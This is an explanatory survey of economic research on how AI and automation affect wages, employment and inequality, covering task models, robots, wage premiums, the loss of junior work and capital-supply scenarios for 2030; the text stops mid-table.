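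In the model, workers with five kinds of skill choose occupations and learn on the job. Language models rated how far AI could automate, augment or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24%. Automation and augmentation account for most of the rise in average wages, while simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality. The occupations that gain the most workers, such as inventory clerks, are often those whose relative pay falls the most.

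Much of the 28% gain in average wages depends on everyone using AI. Lower-skilled workers have been slower to take it up, and when Althoff and Reichardt include a cost of adoption estimated from current use, the gain shrinks to 0.3%. Inequality still falls, by 15%. The 0.3% figure is probably too pessimistic, because current use is a poor guide to adoption in ten years.

The conclusion that inequality falls is based on experiments in which AI helped less skilled workers the most, but those experiments mostly tested AI as an assistant. An agent that writes an entire contract doesn't bring a novice's work closer to an expert's, because neither of them writes it. Which of them then earns more depends on the remaining tasks, as in the earlier models.

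In the model, average skill also falls over time, because people learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability and easier tasks teach them less. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. As a result, law degrees lose value and engineering degrees gain it.

### Exposure spread across a job or concentrated in a few tasks

These models are mostly about who can do a job, while Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, study how many workers employers want. Two jobs with ten tasks each can have the same average exposure if machines get a little better at all ten tasks in the first job and much better at only one task in the second. Only in the second job can workers move their time to tasks that machines haven't affected. Automatic switching removed most of what telephone operators did, whereas a tool that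 files expense claims for academic economists gives them more time for research.

Liu and colleagues tested this on American census data going back to 1850. A language model described each occupation's tasks for every decade up to 2010, and a task counted as exposed when its description closely resembled the patents of the time. Employment later grew more slowly in occupations with higher average exposure. Among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew faster where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

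The pattern is broadly stable except between 1880 and 1920, when the census changed many of its definitions, so most of the analysis starts in 1900. Inventors may also aim at occupations that are already growing or shrinking, but the results held when the analysis used breakthroughs in one field that later led to inventions in another, such as advances in data storage that led to better computers. The results also hold for people already working in an occupation, so they don't just reflect young people choosing other careers.

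The link between exposure and employment also depended on the type of task. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with falling employment throughout the period. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment before the computer age and falling employment after the 1960s. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear link to employment. Liu and colleagues assume that AI will take over cognitive tasks that need little experience, and so expect demand to shift towards occupations with lower pay and less education, reversing the twentieth-century trend.

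A task's resemblance to a patent doesn't show that anyone adopted the technology, but a study closer to actual use reached similar conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that between 2010 and 2023 demand for labour fell in the tasks most exposed to AI and machine learning. According to Liu and colleagues, concentrated exposure offset part of the loss there too.

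Concentrating automation in a few tasks is good for employment but not necessarily for pay. If AI takes over a single task, and that task is what kept newcomers out of the job, both labour demand (D) and labour supply (S) rise. If D rises by 5% and S by 10%, employment grows by 7.5% and pay falls by 2.5%. To predict both employment and pay, we need to know how much of the job AI takes over and how hard the remaining tasks are.

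### Automation of wage premiums

Some workers earn more than they could in another job, for example because a union won them higher pay or because their employer pays extra to keep turnover low. Economists call the difference a rent, or wage premium. It gives employers an additional reason to automate, because replacing a worker with a machine saves them the whole wage, including the premium.

Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour in a unionised plant and could earn $30 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $36. The plant buys the machine and saves $4 an hour, while the worker moves to a $30 job and loses $10. Total income falls by $6 an hour, because the economy gains $30 worth of work in the new job but spends $36 on the machine. Without the $10 wage premium, the plant would not have bought the machine. If the machine costs $25 instead, the plant saves $15 an hour but total income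 rises by only $5. In both cases the plant's saving exceeds the change in total income by the $10 premium, so automation looks more productive to the firm than it is for the economy.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the growth in pay inequality between demographic groups in the United States from 1980 to 2016. They attribute about ten of those 52 percentage points to lost wage premiums. Pay differences within the exposed groups also narrowed, as we would expect if machines replaced the best-paid jobs open to people with a given background. By their estimate, the waste from automating high-premium jobs offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation.

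The 60% to 90% range depends on the extra pay being a true premium. If the extra pay compensates for danger or night shifts, automating the work spares someone an unpleasant job, and there is no waste. If it reflects ability that the data don't record, the worker keeps that ability in the next job. Comparing workers of the same age and education can't fully rule out either possibility. The mechanism is still sound, and it is another reason automation may cut pay without raising output much.

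### Does bargaining power decide who gains?

Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute blame weak pay on power rather than technology. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research has long argued similarly that income has shifted upwards because of policy choices, such as strong patent protection and trade deals that expose factory workers but not doctors to foreign competition. He thinks technology is wrongly blamed for this shift.

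Workers' bargaining power matters most where firms face little competition. If the contract firm has no close rivals, it can keep the $200 that AI saves on each contract, and a strong union could win part of it for the drafters. If rivals pass the full saving on to clients, a firm that gave its drafters a share would have to charge more and would lose orders. Only a union or licensing body that covered the whole industry could prevent that loss.

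A general loss of bargaining power since 1980 can't explain why accounting clerks' pay rose faster than average while a third of their jobs disappeared, though it could explain what happened to inventory clerks, because employers who no longer have to pay a premium can afford to hire more people. It also isn't obvious why unions would have weakened most in occupations where the routine tasks were the ones that required expertise in 1977. A more natural reading is that scarce expertise itself gives workers bargaining power, because an employer can more easily refuse a raise when anyone can be trained for the job in a week.

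The best support for the bargaining view is the evidence on wage premiums, which shows firms using machines to avoid paying wages that workers had won. But if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, four-fifths of automation's effect on inequality came from lower demand for certain workers rather than from lost premiums. Automation also explains only about half of the growth in inequality, so weaker unions and lower minimum wages may have contributed a good deal independently of technology.

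Workers' bargaining power can speed up automation, because a higher wage premium makes more machines worth buying. A union can reduce this risk if it also has a say in retraining or in which machines the firm adopts. On the whole, bargaining power affects how firms and workers divide the gains, but it doesn't explain why the same technology raises pay in one occupation and lowers it in another.

### Automating the work of juniors

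Most experts learned by doing simpler work, which is often what AI does first. The discussion so far has left this out by taking experts as given. In *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), people choose between a career in which they must spend the first half of their working lives as juniors before they can do senior work, and a job that needs no experience and pays the same throughout.

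If α is the share of output that goes to senior work, juniors earn 1 − α until a machine can do their work at a lower cost χ. Junior pay (w_J) then falls to χ, and senior pay becomes

w_S = α × ((1 − α) / w_J)^((1 − α)/α)

Senior pay rises because cheap junior work makes each senior more productive. Suppose α is 0.6, so that a junior earns $40,000 a year and a senior $60,000. A machine that is 10% cheaper than a junior lowers junior pay to $36,000 and raises senior pay to about $64,400. The sum of the two hardly changes, but more of it comes later in the career. If young people value a dollar earned in the second half of their career at 50 cents, the career's value to them falls from $70,000 to $68,200. Some of them choose the other job, so there are fewer seniors a generation later.

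Total output can then fall in the long run. The people who switch would have produced and earned more over a lifetime in the career with experience, since that was their reward for waiting. A machine that saves little doesn't make up for their absence. A very cheap machine does. At a quarter of the original junior wage, senior pay rises to about $151,000, and the career is worth 22% more than before, even though juniors earn only $10,000. (The example keeps the interest rate fixed, whereas in the model it adjusts.)

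In the model, the decline happens without anyone making a mistake or any market failing. It leaves later generations worse off, but people who are already senior when the machine arrives get the higher pay without ever having earned the lower junior wage, so any policy that prevented the decline would hurt them.

Asriyan and colleagues found support for the mechanism in data on American industrial robots, which took over more junior than senior work. In industries where automation fell mainly on junior tasks, employment declined more, the average age of the workforce rose, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. In their model, calibrated to the American economy of 1980, robots still raised total output, including the value of what people do outside the labour force. But so many people left the labour force that almost none of the gain showed up in GDP.

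The evidence on AI fits the model only partly. In the model, lower junior pay drives people away, but ADP payroll records show that hiring of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen while their starting pay has not. If employers keep starting pay fixed and offer fewer junior jobs, the later shortage of seniors could be worse, because some people who want the experience can't get it at any wage. The shortage would matter less to, for example, a law firm that stopped hiring trainees in 2026 if AI learned to do senior work before those trainees would have reached it, or if simplification of the work made their experience unnecessary.

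## The task model: when automation raises or lowers the average wage

When a factory replaces a welder with a robot, pay in that occupation changes. The effect on the average wage also depends on what the displaced workers do next and how much more the economy produces. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model covers both by treating the economy as a list of tasks. In its simplest version, automation raises the average wage only if machines are far cheaper than the workers they replace.

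### How firms divide tasks between people and machines

*Tasks at Work* uses the smartphone as an example of a product that requires many tasks: design, making the chip and screen, assembly, quality checks, advertising and delivery. Firms give each task to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker paid $50 an hour checks ten invoices an hour, so each check costs $5. A computer system that costs $60 an hour and checks fifteen does each check for $4, so the firm gives it the task.

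We can line up all the tasks in the economy, from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. The boundary between machine work and human work is the point on this line where a worker and a machine cost the same. Automation moves this boundary because machines become good enough to take over tasks that people used to do.

The simplest version assumes that all workers are alike and employed, that firms compete, and that the amount of capital is fixed. It also sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) to 1, so each task gets a constant share of total spending however cheap it becomes. So if people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks, the labour share is 60%.

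The wage identity splits the change in the average wage into a rise in output per worker and a fall in the labour share, and the model supplies the size of each. Let s be the share of tasks that people do, and a the share of all tasks that machines newly take over. Let π be the log cost saving, the natural logarithm of the worker's cost divided by the machine's cost. Output per worker rises by about a × π. The labour share falls from s to s − a, a proportional fall of a/s. Together these give

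change in log wage ≈ a × (π − 1/s)

The productivity effect is a × π, and the displacement effect is a/s. π is close to the percentage saving when the saving is small, but exceeds it when the saving is large, because firms use more of a task when it becomes cheaper.

The table shows what happens when people do 60% of tasks and machines take over another 1% of all tasks.

| Machine's cost relative to the worker's | Output per worker | Labour share (proportional change) | Average wage |
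|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.11% | −1.67% | −1.56% |
| 55% | +0.60% | −1.67% | −1.07% |
| 19% | +1.67% | −1.67% | no change |
| 5% | +3.00% | −1.67% | +1.33% |

The average wage rises only if π exceeds 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 log points, which means the machine must cost less than about 19% of what the worker costs. Suppose output per worker is $100,000, so that workers earn $60,000, and a machine that costs half as much as the workers takes over one task in a hundred. Output per worker rises to about $100,700. The owners of capital now receive 41% of it and workers receive 59%, or about $59,400, so the average wage falls by 1%.

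As automation proceeds, machines must be cheaper relative to workers for further automation to raise the average wage, because each task lost is a larger share of the work that remains. The machine must cost less than 13.5% as much as the worker when people do half of all tasks, and less than 4% as much when they do 30%.

It also depends on σ. For other values of σ, *Tasks at Work* measures the saving as

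π = (1 − c^(1−σ)) / (1 − σ)

where c is the machine's cost as a fraction of the worker's. The average wage still rises only if π exceeds 1/s. With a σ of 0.5, the machine must cost less than 3% of the worker, and with a σ of 1.5, less than about 30%. If σ is below 0.4, even a machine that costs nothing to run lowers the average wage when people do 60% of tasks. When tasks are strong complements, a very cheap supply of one of them is of little use without more of the others.

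The most important assumption is that the amount of capital is fixed. *Tasks at Work* shows that automation must raise the average wage if investors can supply any number of machines at a constant price, markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant. The 19% threshold therefore applies to the period before investment adjusts, or to an economy in which it can't.

### So-so automation

The displacement effect is the same in every row of the table because people lose the same tasks whatever the machine costs. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker therefore has the full displacement effect but adds almost nothing to output. This is so-so automation at the level of the whole economy. Firms still adopt such machines because they compare their own costs and have no reason to consider the average wage.

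According to Restrepo, savings are small when either the machine is mediocre or the workers it replaces were already good at the task and inexpensive. The same welding robot can therefore be so-so in a country with low wages and valuable in one where welders are scarce.

A more capable machine can be better for wages than a mediocre one if it does the same tasks more cheaply. But more capable machines usually take over more tasks too, and the harm to wages from this can outweigh the benefit of lower costs. For example, if a new system takes over 5% of tasks instead of 1%, and costs 55% as much as the workers it replaces instead of 90%, the wage loss grows from about 1.6% to more than 5%.

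### New tasks and better machines

Automation has gone on for two centuries without driving people's share of tasks to zero, so something must have offset it. Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise new tasks. Advances in imaging made radiology a major occupation, and smartphones with GPS made it possible to drive for a ride-sharing platform. Machines can also improve at tasks they took over long ago, as when a factory replaces its steam engine with an electric motor. This takes no tasks from people, and the extra output raises the value of the work they still do.

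Let n be the number of new tasks for people as a fraction of all existing tasks, and v the log gap between what a new task is worth and what it costs. Let g be the percentage improvement of machines at tasks they already do. With σ at 1, the formula becomes

change in log wage ≈ a(π − 1/s) + n(v + 1/s − 1) + (1 − s)g

If people do 60 of 100 tasks and gain one new task, they do 61 of 101. The labour share rises from 60% to 60.4%, a proportional gain of about 0.7%, which is where the 1/s − 1 comes from. In the last term, a 1% improvement in all the tasks machines do raises output, and with it the average wage, by 0.4%, because machines do 40% of tasks.

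When machines that cost half as much as workers take over 1% of all tasks, the average wage falls by about 1%. Adding about 1.5% more tasks for people would offset this fall, even if v is zero and the new tasks are worth only what they cost. A 2.4% improvement in the machines already in use would also offset it.

Augmentation, which makes workers more productive at their existing tasks, can lower their pay. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a better tool makes a small group of workers 1% more productive at their usual tasks. They supply 1% more of something that others need in nearly fixed amounts, so its price falls by 2% and their pay falls by 1%. New tasks let the same workers spread their hours over more kinds of work, so they don't oversupply any one kind. *Tasks at Work* therefore objects to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting", because the word suggests that the technology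 is sure to raise their pay.

Studies of investment support the distinction between automation and better machines. Restrepo reports that in American industries that went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, value added rose by 12.5%, employment fell by about 6%, and the labour share fell by five percentage points. By contrast, Curtis and colleagues found that American firms given tax breaks for equipment invested and hired more without any fall in their labour share, and Hirvonen and colleagues found the same for Finnish firms given subsidies for machinery. Restrepo argues that these firms mostly bought more of the machines they already used, or machines for new products. Aghion and colleagues, who found the same pattern for imported automation equipment in France, think instead that automation itself expanded sales enough to outweigh the lost tasks. This could explain the rise in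 employment, but it is harder to reconcile with a stable labour share, because selling more does not by itself return any tasks to people.

### Displacement and new tasks in the United States, 1947–2017

NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* summarises research in which Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of displacement and new tasks across the whole American economy. They started with growth in the total wage bill and subtracted the parts due to higher output, shifts between industries, and firms' responses to changing wages and capital costs. This left the unexplained change in each industry's labour share. They counted falls as displacement and rises as the effect of new tasks.

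| | Displacement, per year | New tasks, per year | Net effect, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | about zero |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

These figures concern total demand for labour, so they bear on the average wage rather than relative pay. A net loss of 0.35% a year adds up over thirty years, and on this estimate the average wage in 2017 was about 10% lower than if it had kept pace with output per worker since 1987. Automation may still have raised the average wage, since the estimate does not separate the output that automation added from other output growth.

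The main weakness is that Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe tasks directly. They assumed that in any five-year period an industry either automates or creates new tasks, so an industry that loses 2% of its tasks and gains another 2% shows up as having done neither. Anything else that lowers the labour share, such as wider profit margins, also counts as displacement. Restrepo replies that most of the fall in the labour share happened in manufacturing, where margins appear to have risen the least. He also cites direct data on capital, in which greater use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery explains about half of the decline in labour shares across 49 industries between 1987 and 2016. That makes automation a major cause of the decline, but the estimated split between displacement and new tasks could still contain large errors.

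### Industrial robots and local wages

Robots provide a clearer test because robots plainly replace people and researchers can count them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42% and the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, which are local labour markets, between 1990 and 2007. A zone counted as more exposed if it specialised in industries where robots were advancing quickly. A local boom can both raise wages and lead firms to buy robots, so the comparison relied on advances in robotics that originated abroad, mainly in Europe and Japan. The 2017 version of *Robots and Jobs* reports that the most exposed zones had not followed a different trend before 1990. The effect was also separate from those of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring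 and other computer equipment. Wage estimates in that version ranged from 0.25% to 0.5%, so the published figure of 0.42% is less exact than it looks.

Relative to other zones, a zone with one more robot per thousand workers saw wages fall by about 0.8% and the employment rate by 0.4 points. According to MIT Sloan, the headline figure of 0.42% applies to the average wage in the country as a whole, where robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs. The national loss is smaller because the whole country shares the gains from cheaper goods, while the lost jobs are mostly local. A comparison between zones can't measure a gain that all zones share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated it with a model. The 0.42% therefore depends on how large the savings from robots were and how they spread.

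Restrepo cites a finding by Dauth and colleagues that each additional robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, similar to the two or three in the United States. Unlike in the United States, however, total employment in the exposed regions did not fall. Young people entering the labour market found work in business services instead. Restrepo suggests that the savings from robots were larger in Germany, or that more of them stayed in the exposed regions because companies there build and install robots. The number of jobs lost to each robot therefore does not reliably predict the overall effect on workers.

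### Automation and the American wage structure since 1980

With several groups of workers, the simple formula applies to each of them:

change in a group's log wage ≈ growth of output − share of the group's tasks lost

The productivity effect raises every group's pay by the same percentage as output grows, but the displacement effect lowers pay only for the group that loses tasks. If output rises by 3% and machine operators lose 10% of their tasks, their pay falls by 7%, while nurses who lose none gain 3%. The gap is ten points, and it would be the same if output rose by 12%. The pay gap between exposed and other occupations therefore reflects the displacement effect and not the productivity effect.

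*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compares 500 groups of Americans, defined by education, sex, age, race and country of birth. It measures how much each group had specialised in routine work in industries where automation later pushed down the labour share. This measure explains 50% to 70% of the changes in relative pay between 1980 and 2016. Older theories, in which technology makes educated workers more productive, explain about 10%.

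*Tasks at Work* added new tasks to the comparison. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation, pay fell by 12% relative to other groups, and hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. In a group that gained 10% more tasks, relative pay rose by 8.5% and hours per person rose by 26%. Both pay changes are close to the 10% that the simple formula gives, though the formula holds hours fixed. Displacement and new tasks together explain 67% to 84% of the changes in pay between groups.

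All of these percentages measure how groups fared relative to one another. To estimate changes in living standards, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to account for the savings from automation, shifts between industries, and what they call ripple effects. Machine operators who lose tasks may apply for warehouse work, which lowers warehouse pay and leads some warehouse workers to look elsewhere. These effects hurt groups that lost no tasks, so a simple comparison between groups can understate the harm from automation as well as miss the gains.

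In the full calculation, automation reduced real pay by 8.8% for men without a high-school diploma, more than half of their actual 15% fall, and by 2.3% for women without one. Automation raised total factor productivity by only 3.4% over 36 years, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo consider much of this automation "so-so". Restrepo puts the resulting gain in the average wage at about 6%, or less than 0.2% a year.

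The calculation behind the 6% assumes that capital is available at a constant price, and under that assumption the average wage can't fall. The data affect only the size of the gain, so the 6% isn't evidence that automation raises the average wage. The losses of men without a diploma are also less certain than the relative results, because if the savings were larger than Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed, everyone's pay would be higher and these men would have lost less.

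### The difficulty of counting tasks

Restrepo concedes that economists can't yet say what share of workers' tasks machines have taken over in the last ten years, or whether automation has accelerated since the 1980s. So nobody has good figures for a in the formula, and estimates of π exist for only a few technologies, such as robots.

Whether patent data show automation raising or lowering employment can depend on how researchers define automation. Mann and Püttmann classified a patent as automation if it described a device that works independently, and found that employment grew in American regions whose industries received many such patents. Coelli and colleagues counted only inventions that could substitute for workers' tasks, and found that employment fell. Mann and Püttmann's broader definition covered 90% of patents in computing and communications, including many for inventions that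 replaced no workers. The narrower definition is closer to the task model.

New tasks are even harder to measure, because researchers have to recognise work that did not exist before. Autor and colleagues compared patents with the job titles in a census index, assuming that inventions related to a title help people do that job. They found that employment grew in occupations with many such inventions. But a new title may just rename old work, and new work can go on for years before it gets its own title. The census may also add titles to an occupation because its employment is already growing.

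### When AI learns from the work it has yet to take over

In the formula, a, π and g can each take any value. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) links them through the data that AI systems learn from. Performing a task generates data about it, such as recordings of calls or a law firm's past cases. More data make machines better at tasks they already do and eventually good enough to take over new ones.

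In their model, 1% more data on a task makes capital η% more productive at it, where η is between 0 and 1. People's productivity at each task stays fixed. The wage is

w = (Y × m × ψ^(σ−1) / L)^(1/σ)

where Y is output, m is the share of tasks that people still do, ψ is a worker's productivity and L is the number of workers. Only Y and m change over time. If output grows tenfold while people's share of tasks shrinks to a tenth, the wage stays where it was.

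Farboodi and colleagues prove that if σ is at most 1/η, wages rise at first and then level off, because the productivity and displacement effects cancel exactly in the long run. At the boundary between people's tasks and machines' tasks, a worker and a machine cost the same, so the wage equals the cost of replacing a worker there. In the long run, machines improve at all tasks at about the same rate, and the cost of renting one rises just as fast, so the cost of replacing a worker stops changing and so does the wage. If machines improve by 3% a year, people's share of tasks shrinks by about 3% a year.

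If σ is above 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, wages grow without limit instead. Capital concentrates in the tasks that machines already do well, which generate still more data, and machines never learn enough to take over the rest. Farboodi and colleagues use an η of 0.2 for illustration, so σ would have to exceed 5. Tasks would have to be very easy to substitute for one another, whereas *Tasks at Work* treats a σ below 1 as the realistic case.

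For a given set of machines, workers benefit when their tasks are hard to do without, because better machines make those tasks more valuable. In the data-driven model, however, the economy keeps performing such tasks while machines do them badly, and this produces the data for automating them. Tasks that are easy to do without are also eventually automated if what AI learns from one task helps it with others. When these spillovers connect all tasks, directly or through a chain, the economy approaches full automation whatever the values of σ and η.

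Approaching full automation can take a very long time. If η is 0.2 and the amount of capital is fixed, people's share of tasks eventually shrinks so slowly that each time it halves, the economy is sixteen times as old as at the previous halving, counting from when data began to accumulate. Wages may also level off well above today's level. They level off even if capital grows, although automation is then faster.

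The result depends on machines improving without limit as data accumulate and on the list of tasks never growing. New tasks would raise the labour share most when people do few of the existing ones. If people do only 10% of tasks, adding 1% more tasks, all done by people, raises the labour share by about 9%, compared with 0.7% if they do 60%. For wages to keep growing, people would need a steady supply of new tasks and enough time doing each one before machines learned it from them.

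## The supply of capital and the gap between average pay and pay in exposed occupations

In the task model, automation can lower the average wage if the number of machines is fixed, but not if investors supply any number of them at an unchanged price. Real economies are between these two cases, and Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the effect on wages as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. The elasticity of capital supply (κ) measures how readily capital accumulates, as the percentage rise in the capital stock when the rent on capital (the yearly price of using a machine) rises by 1%.

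### How workers and owners of capital divide a gain

The yearly rent on a machine is the return its owner wants plus the value the machine loses that year. If the owner wants 6.5% a year and the machine loses 5% of its value, a $100,000 machine rents for $11,500 a year.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers receive $60 billion and the owners of machines receive $40 billion in rent. A new technology then lets the same workers and machines produce $103 billion. If the rent on each machine stays the same, workers receive $63 billion, a raise of 5%. If machines are scarce and rents rise by 5%, owners receive $42 billion and pay rises by only 1.7%. If rents rise by 10%, owners receive $44 billion and pay falls by 1.7%. For small changes, with s as the labour share,

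s × change in average wage + (1 − s) × change in rent ≈ gain in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Displacement doesn't appear in this equation, but it affects wages through the rental price of machines. When machines take over tasks from people, firms want more machines, and the rental price rises unless investors supply the extra ones.

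### Why a constant return gives workers the whole gain

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, make the most general case that technology raises the average wage. In their simplest version there is one kind of worker and one good, which people can either consume or use as a machine. Workers receive the output that remains after the owners of K machines have collected their rent:

total wages = output − (r + δ) × K

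Here r is the interest rate and δ is depreciation. Better technology raises output. Firms may also add machines until the last one produces just enough to cover its rent, so a small addition leaves total wages unchanged. If r is constant, the whole gain therefore goes to workers, whether the technology assists or replaces them.

The argument assumes that firms compete, that twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much, and that the interest rate stays constant. It also compares economies that have fully adjusted, so it doesn't describe the years of adjustment. If the economy produces several goods, the argument also requires that the price of investment goods not rise relative to that of consumer goods, and in most data this relative price falls.

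With several kinds of workers, the average wage still rises, but some kinds can lose, and there may be no demand for their work even at a wage of zero. Everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations (an infinite θ), because pay in all occupations then rises or falls together. Free movement is a fair assumption for young people choosing a career, but not for a 55-year-old accountant. Caselli and Manning also conclude in the 2017 paper that at least one kind of worker must gain, but in the published version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), they write only that technology is "unlikely" to lower every worker's wage.

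The result can fail if robots need a scarce material, such as a rare earth, whose owners then collect the gain, or if technology weakens competition and firms widen their profit margins. A rising interest rate would have a similar effect, but Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology should raise it.

### Why the supply of savings is limited

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) give such a reason in *Uneven Growth*. Textbook models treat all households as one family that lives forever. The family saves more whenever the return on capital exceeds the rate at which it discounts the future, and the extra capital brings the return back down to that rate. In the long run, the supply of capital is therefore unlimited at a constant return.

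Real families lose their fortunes. Heirs spend them, businesses fail, and many people start adult life with nothing but their wages. Moll and colleagues represent all of this with a yearly probability p that a household loses its wealth. To hold more capital relative to wages, an economy needs the remaining savers to build up wealth faster, and they do so only for a higher return. Without growth or depreciation,

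return = ρ + p × b × capital's share of income

where ρ is people's impatience and b is their reluctance to postpone consumption. Suppose ρ is 4%, p is 4.5% and b is 2. If automation raises capital's share of income from 20% to 30%, the return rises from 5.8% to 6.7%. The capital stock grows from 3.4 years' worth of output to 4.5. At a constant return it would have grown to 5.2.

Moll and colleagues applied the model to the United States between 1980 and 2014. They assumed that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share and made each automated task 30% cheaper. Under these assumptions, automation raises total factor productivity by only 2.5%. In their example, the return on capital rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, and the average wage is 3% lower in 2020 and 1% lower in the long run than it would have been without this automation. If the supply of capital were unlimited, the average wage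 would be higher in the long run than without this automation.

The 1% fall is too close to zero to take literally. At the 1980 capital share, a rise in the return from 6.5% to 7.2% would offset about 2 of the 2.5 percentage points and leave workers with a small gain. The paper explains the fall with a rise in the return of a full percentage point. Its later, richer version of the model gives a roughly stagnant average wage, which is a safer reading.

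American data support the claim that the return on capital can rise for decades. Three measures of the return on business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, although interest rates on safe assets fell. Automation is only one possible cause, since Moll and colleagues show that wider profit margins or lower taxes on capital would also raise the return.

How much savers respond to higher returns is harder to establish. In the model, one extra percentage point of return raises the capital stock by about 50% in the long run (a κ of about 6). Moll and colleagues consider this a cautious choice, because much of the evidence points to a weaker response. Brülhart, Gruber, Krapf and Schmidheiny, in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, studied Swiss wealth taxes, where a cut of one percentage point is similar to an extra point of return. Reported wealth rose by at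 least 43% within six years of such a cut. Although this is close to the model's 50%, nearly half of the response came from wealthy people moving house and from higher property prices, and saving explained only a small part of the rest. Six years may be too short for savings to build up, but the study does not support a κ as high as 6 over the few years in which AI might spread.

A single country can also borrow abroad, so its κ may be well above what its own savers provide. Foreign borrowing helps less when many countries automate at once and compete for the same savings.

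### A wage equation for AI

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could affect American wages by 2030 if the supply of capital is limited. It compares scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI, but the equations are public and anyone can change the inputs, so the assumptions deserve more attention than Anthropic's motive.

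Let x be the share of people's work that AI performs or assists with, weighted by pay, and let π be the log cost saving on that work. Let f be the fraction of it that AI does alone, and q the number of new tasks for people per task automated. If R is the change in the log rent on capital, then

change in log wage ≈ xπ − ((1 − s)/s) × R

R ≈ [xπ + f × x × (1 − q − (1 − σ)π)/(1 − s)] / (κ + σ/s)

The first term in the square brackets is the capital firms need to keep up with higher output. The second is mostly the capital that takes over people's tasks. A high κ keeps the rent down because investors respond with more machines. When κ is 0 and σ is 1, with full automation and no new tasks, the equations reduce to the task model's formula for a fixed stock of capital.

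In the paper's example for 2030, AI is involved in 12% of the work and lowers its cost by 0.45 log points, or 36%. If the rent on capital doesn't change, the average wage is 5.5% higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues instead set κ at 3, half the value in *Uneven Growth*. The rent then rises by 4.6%, which takes the return after depreciation from 6.5% to 7.0%. The average wage is only 1.9% higher (the approximate equations above give 2.4%), so about two-thirds of the workers' potential gain goes to the owners of capital.

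Setting κ at 3 is a compromise. Korinek and colleagues accept that five years of ordinary saving would imply a lower value, but argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which firms finance on a world market and build in a year or two. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that the scenarios leave out political obstacles such as opposition to data centres, which would lower κ.

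### How elastic the supply of capital must be

The average wage rises only if κ exceeds a threshold:

κ* ≈ (1/s) × [1 − s − σ + f × ((1 − q)/π − (1 − σ))]

If AI does all of the affected work alone and creates no new tasks, this simplifies to

κ* ≈ 1/(sπ) − 1

The table uses a labour share of 60%. Its last column shows the solution to the paper's full equations when machines take over 12% of people's work and σ is 0.5.

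| Machine's cost relative to the worker's | Log saving (π) | Threshold κ*, approximate | Threshold κ*, full equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.20 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| 64% | 0.45 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 45% | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 19% | 1.67 | 0 | 0.6 |

So-so automation can raise the average wage only if the supply of capital is very elastic, because firms need many more machines but save little money with which to pay for them.

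When machines take over a large amount of work, the approximation understates the κ needed to keep the average wage from falling. For a saving of 0.45, a κ of 3 is enough under the approximation, but under the full equations the average wage falls by about 1%. In the paper's example the wage rises at the same κ because AI assists workers rather than replacing them in a quarter of the affected work, and because one new task appears for every four that AI automates. The threshold also depends on the starting labour share. At 53%, the latest official figure for American businesses outside farming, the approximate threshold for a saving of 0.45 rises from 2.7 to 3.2.

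Under pure augmentation (f = 0), the threshold is negative, so the average wage rises whatever the value of κ. This result depends on σ being greater than capital's share of income, which is 40%. If σ were below that share, tasks would be so hard to substitute for one another that firms would need extra capital to match the extra work. With almost no new capital, even augmentation could then lower the average wage.

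### Three scenarios for 2030

All the scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could help with 14% of people's work and people were using it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The estimates come from records of how people use Claude and from a government survey of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
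| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work affected (x) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log cost saving (π) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Fraction that AI does alone (f) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (q) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

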